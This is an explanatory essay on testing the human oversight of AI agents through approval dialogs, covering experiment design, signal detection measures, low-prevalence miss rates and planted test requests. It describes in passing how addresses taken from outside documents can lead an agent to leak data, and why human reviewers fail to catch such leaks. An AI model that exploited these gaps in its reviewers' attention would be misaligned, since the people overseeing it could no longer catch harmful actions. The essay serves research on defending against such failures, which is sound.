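A dialog can describe an action accurately and still leave people approving the same requests as before. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check the human oversight that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that its user has had training. This is cheap but doesn't show that anyone would press the button in time. An experiment can measure whether people catch bad outputs, but it takes money and expertise, its results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody knows how often to repeat it. The researchers suggest combining the methods. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that an agent's dialog is accurate, but would need an experiment to find out what people decide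 when they see it.

### A procedure

1. State the decision the dialog should improve, such as whether to send customer data to an address the firm has never used.
2. Choose a comparison dialog with the same facts.
3. Prepare harmful and harmless requests with known right answers.
4. Measure people's decisions, understanding, time and confidence.
5. Measure them again after people have used the dialog for weeks.

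Researchers should decide which requests count as harmful, and choose their main measure and analysis, before they see any data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared four approval dialogs but did not register its analyses in advance, so it calls them exploratory.

To test whether a layout helps, a designer needs to compare two dialogs that show the same facts, as the ledger and the log did in that experiment. To test whether a fact helps, the designer should keep the layout the same and leave only that fact out of one dialog. If the layout and the facts both change at once, a good result won't show which change to keep.

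The test set should pair each harmful request with a harmless one that looks much like it. For example, it could pair sending the customer list to the stranger with sending the same list to the firm's accountant. The set should also include a harmless request that came from an outsider, such as a one-line acknowledgement, and a harmful one that did not, such as one with a mistyped address. Otherwise people could get every answer right by refusing whatever an outsider suggested. A few dialogs should contain a wrong or incomplete statement, which the ledger's designers consider a necessary next study.

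### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Harmful requests approved ÷ harmful requests shown | Falls if people refuse everything |
| Legitimate approval rate | Harmless requests approved ÷ harmless requests shown | Rises if people approve everything |
| Comprehension | Questions about the action's effect, with the dialog still visible | People may look for the answer only because someone asked |
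| Recall | Questions about the origin and recipient, after the dialog has closed | Tests memory as well as attention |
| Decision time | Median seconds from display to click | A long pause may be reading, confusion or a phone call |
| Calibration | Stated confidence compared with right and wrong decisions | Also depends on how often people are right |

Recall questions should wait until after the last decision, or go to only some of the participants, because someone who has just had to say where an address came from will look for its source in the next dialog. The first question should be neutral. Li and colleagues first asked, "Did you notice anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output?", and only then asked for a description. An open question such as "Who would have received the file?" is better than a list of options, because people can guess from a list.

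Observing whether people behave carefully is a poor substitute for these measures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a bug the available checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these bugs while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the bug, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. The researchers therefore measured separately how watchful people felt, what they did, and whether they caught the problem.

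Workload is also worth measuring if people will use the dialog all day. In the four-dialog experiment, participants gave the conventional prompt an average workload score of 27.3 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 43.0 for the ledger and 44.3 for the log.

A common measure of calibration is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − result)²

The result is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone makes four decisions, is 90% sure of each, and gets three right. The score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 4 = 0.21. Someone with the same results who was 75% sure each time would score 0.19.

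The score also improves when people get more decisions right. It was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger, but people who always stated a confidence equal to their group's accuracy would have scored 0.174 and 0.155, a gap almost as large. Most of the ledger's apparent advantage in calibration therefore comes from its users' higher accuracy. Researchers should also report how confident people were when they approved something harmful.

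### Better judgement or more refusals

A lower unsafe approval rate may only mean that people refuse more requests of every kind, including safe ones. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell unsafe requests from safe ones separately from how readily they refuse. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study human oversight of AI.

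In this theory, every request gives the reviewer an impression of danger, which is stronger on average for harmful requests. The reviewer refuses when the impression exceeds a threshold, called the criterion (*c*). Sensitivity (*d*′) is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused and *F* is the share of harmless requests refused, then:

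- *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A *d*′ of 0 means people can't tell the two kinds of request apart. A higher *c* means they are more reluctant to refuse.

People who used the ledger refused 91 of 120 harmful requests (75.8%) and 17 of 120 harmless ones (14.2%). This gives *d*′ = 0.70 − (−1.07) = 1.77. The same calculation for all four dialogs gives:

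| Dialog | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With more information, people both judged better and refused more readily. If users of the conventional prompt had refused 14.2% of harmless requests without judging any better, they would have refused about 57% of harmful ones. So about 12 of the 31 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the ledger could come just from people being more willing to refuse. The difference in *d*′ between the log and the ledger is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.27 even assuming every decision was independent. That is too uncertain to show that the ledger's layout improved judgement.

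The formula fails if someone refuses every harmful request, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of harmful requests. Six refusals out of six then become 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

### When harmful requests are rare

Half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, and people refused about one harmless request for every five harmful ones. If only one in 1,000 requests were harmful and people still refused 75.8% of harmful requests and 14.2% of harmless ones, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests and an average of 0.758 harmful ones per 1,000. That is about 187 harmless requests refused for each harmful one stopped.

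The conventional prompt would do no better on this measure, with about 185 legitimate requests refused for each harmful one stopped. The ledger would stop more harmful requests, with nearly the same number of legitimate requests refused for each one.

At the rates in the experiment, an office worker who answered ten prompts a day would wrongly refuse more than one, and would not tolerate that for long. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of permission prompts. The experiment's rates would therefore change in ordinary use, and research on visual search suggests how they would change.

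In these studies, people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained a target and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller for professional screeners and radiologists than for novices. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished.

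The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. An agent's users rarely learn that they have approved a leak, so they may shift less than people in those experiments. But they find out about mistaken refusals, for instance when a supplier complains about a missing reply. That one-sided feedback would push them towards approving.

The next table shows what would happen if *d*′ stayed the same and only the criterion moved.

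| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused, conventional prompt | Harmful requests refused, ledger |
|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 57% | 76% |
| 3% | 27% | 46% |
| 1% | 14% | 29% |

If ledger users refused 3% of harmless requests, they would approve more than half of the harmful ones. The ledger would still be the better dialog, but its unsafe approval rate would be more than twice the expected 24.2%.

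Some of this shift is sensible. A formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold. If only mistakes have a cost, a person should refuse when the evidence is more than β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where:

β = (share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a wrongful approval)

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs $5 and an approved leak costs $5,000. When half the requests are harmful, β is 0.001, so people should refuse unless the evidence overwhelmingly suggests that a request is safe. When one in 1,000 requests is harmful, β is about 1, so people should refuse only if the evidence points towards harm. So people who refuse fewer requests at work than in a laboratory are not necessarily careless.

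Inattention may matter as well. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If users' attention also wanders when they review an agent's confirmation dialogs, *d*′ would fall too, the table above is optimistic, and describing the recipient more clearly wouldn't help users who aren't reading the description.

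### How many decisions a test needs

The unsafe approval rate was 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger. The experiment had 120 decisions on harmful requests in each group, but a study needs roughly 460 independent decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

One person's decisions resemble each other, because some people are cautious throughout and others approve nearly everything, so a test that collects several decisions from each person needs a larger sample. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how similar they are. If each person judges six harmful requests and ρ = 0.2, the sample doubles from 460 decisions per group to 920, or from 77 people to about 153. The analysis also has to allow for this similarity, which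 the four-dialog study did by modelling differences between people and between scenarios.

Showing that a dialog does little damage to legitimate work can take even more data. The ledger's designers could not rule out that it lowered the approval rate for harmless requests by more than five percentage points compared with the log. If the true approval rate were 87% for both, ruling this out would take about 710 independent decisions on harmless requests in each group.

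### Making the test realistic

Study participants who play a role have little to lose. Li and colleagues supplied working email accounts and documents, and every participant in their validation survey found the tasks at least somewhat realistic, but leaking an invented applicant's details harms nobody. Egelman and colleagues gave participants more to lose in their phishing study by having them buy things with their own credit cards. In a test of an agent's dialog, participants could use their own mailboxes, with a system that intercepts every test email before it leaves.

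Telling participants that a study is about security puts them on guard, as it did with the players of Wauters's game. Hiding the purpose requires some deception. Li and colleagues obtained informed consent under a protocol approved by an ethics board, and used a tutorial to focus participants on their tasks. Responsible researchers also make sure that no approval can cause real harm, explain the deception afterwards, and let participants withdraw their data. Someone who has just "leaked" a customer list may feel foolish or fear for their job, so they should learn the truth immediately.

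Paying testers can affect their answers. Li and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% for earlier work on the recruitment site Prolific. Such people may be reluctant to refuse a step in a task they are paid to finish. A bonus for correct decisions would give them a reason to be careful, but it would also reveal what the researchers are measuring. Any bonus should reward correct approvals as well as correct refusals.

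Field trials avoid most of these problems. A company can randomly assign each user one of two dialogs and compare how long users take to respond, how often they refuse and how many turn the prompts off. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that weakens Anthropic's comparison of real sessions.

A field trial can't easily measure unsafe approvals, though. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a company would need about 460,000 requests per group to get 460 harmful ones, and it wouldn't know which ones they were.

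### Planting test requests in real work

Testers can plant fake harmful requests among the real ones. The system shows each fake request, records the user's answer and never runs the action. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and suggest that organisations give people who miss them a break, a different task or retraining.

Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot an inserted picture learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard have to take more training.

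Planted tests may also improve detection. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback, either spread throughout or in one block where half the displays had a target. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

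Later experiments suggest that the tests worked by making targets seem more common. The tests mainly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. A firm that plants only misspelled addresses may therefore train its staff to notice misspellings and little else. Planted requests should include correctly spelled addresses from outside documents, files that contain more than their names suggest, and folders open to the public.

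In that experiment, spreading the tests out raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. An office could hardly make a quarter of its prompts fake attacks, and nobody knows whether one fake attack a week would have any effect.

Other research is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A firm might do better to require a second person's approval for a very sensitive disclosure.

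Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Staff who want a good score could refuse everything unusual, so a firm must also track whether they approve legitimate requests.

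The results are also too imprecise for judging individuals. Someone who receives one test a week for three months and catches nine of 13 has a catch rate of 69%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 87%. Combined results from 200 people would give a much more precise measure of how well the dialog works, and the firm could store them without names.

People may also start to treat every strange request as a drill. A user might then approve a real attack out of curiosity, or refuse it without reporting it. Staff should therefore know that tests occur, and the system should identify each test as soon as the user answers. A company that sells agents to the public has less right to deceive its users than an employer has to deceive its staff, so it should ask users to opt in to tests.

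### Separating the effects of origin and recipient

A two-by-two experiment could measure how much it helps to show where an address came from, and whether that still helps once the dialog describes the recipient. All participants would see their own request, the exact action and a summary of the data. The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

| | No recipient line | Recipient line |
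|---|---|---|
| **No origin line** | Common facts only | "Your firm has never written to this address" |
| **Origin line** | "This address came from a document attached to an email" | Both lines |

For each request, the system would fill in these lines with the relevant facts. If a version leaves out a line, it should show an unimportant one of similar length instead, such as the time the agent prepared the email. Otherwise, a difference between versions might come from the dialog's length.

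Four hundred office workers could use the dialogs in their own work for six weeks, after agreeing to occasional tests. Each week, the system would plant one harmful request and a matching harmless one. Half of the harmful requests would use an address from an outside document. The rest would imitate a typing mistake by changing one letter in an address the user had entered.

The recipient line should help with both kinds of harmful request. The origin line should help with the first kind but might do harm with the second, because "You typed this address" could reassure people. If so, the dialog should show the origin only when it gives people a reason for doubt.

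To estimate the effect of the origin line, the researchers would compare everyone who saw it with everyone who did not, and do the same for the recipient line. Each side of a comparison would have 200 people and 1,200 decisions on harmful requests. With ρ = 0.2, those decisions are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, enough to detect a difference of 8.3 points across both kinds of request. It would be harder to establish whether one line makes the other unnecessary, because the experiment could reliably detect such an interaction only if it were about 15 points or more.

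The researchers should also compare the first two weeks with the last two, since a line that helps only while it is new has little use. If each person answers 50 real requests a week, about 2% of all requests would be harmful tests. That is far more realistic than making half of them harmful, but the tests might keep people alert. To check this, another 100 people could use the version with both lines and receive a single harmful test in the final week. If they approved harmful requests much more often than the regularly tested group, the main results would be too optimistic for a product without planted tests.
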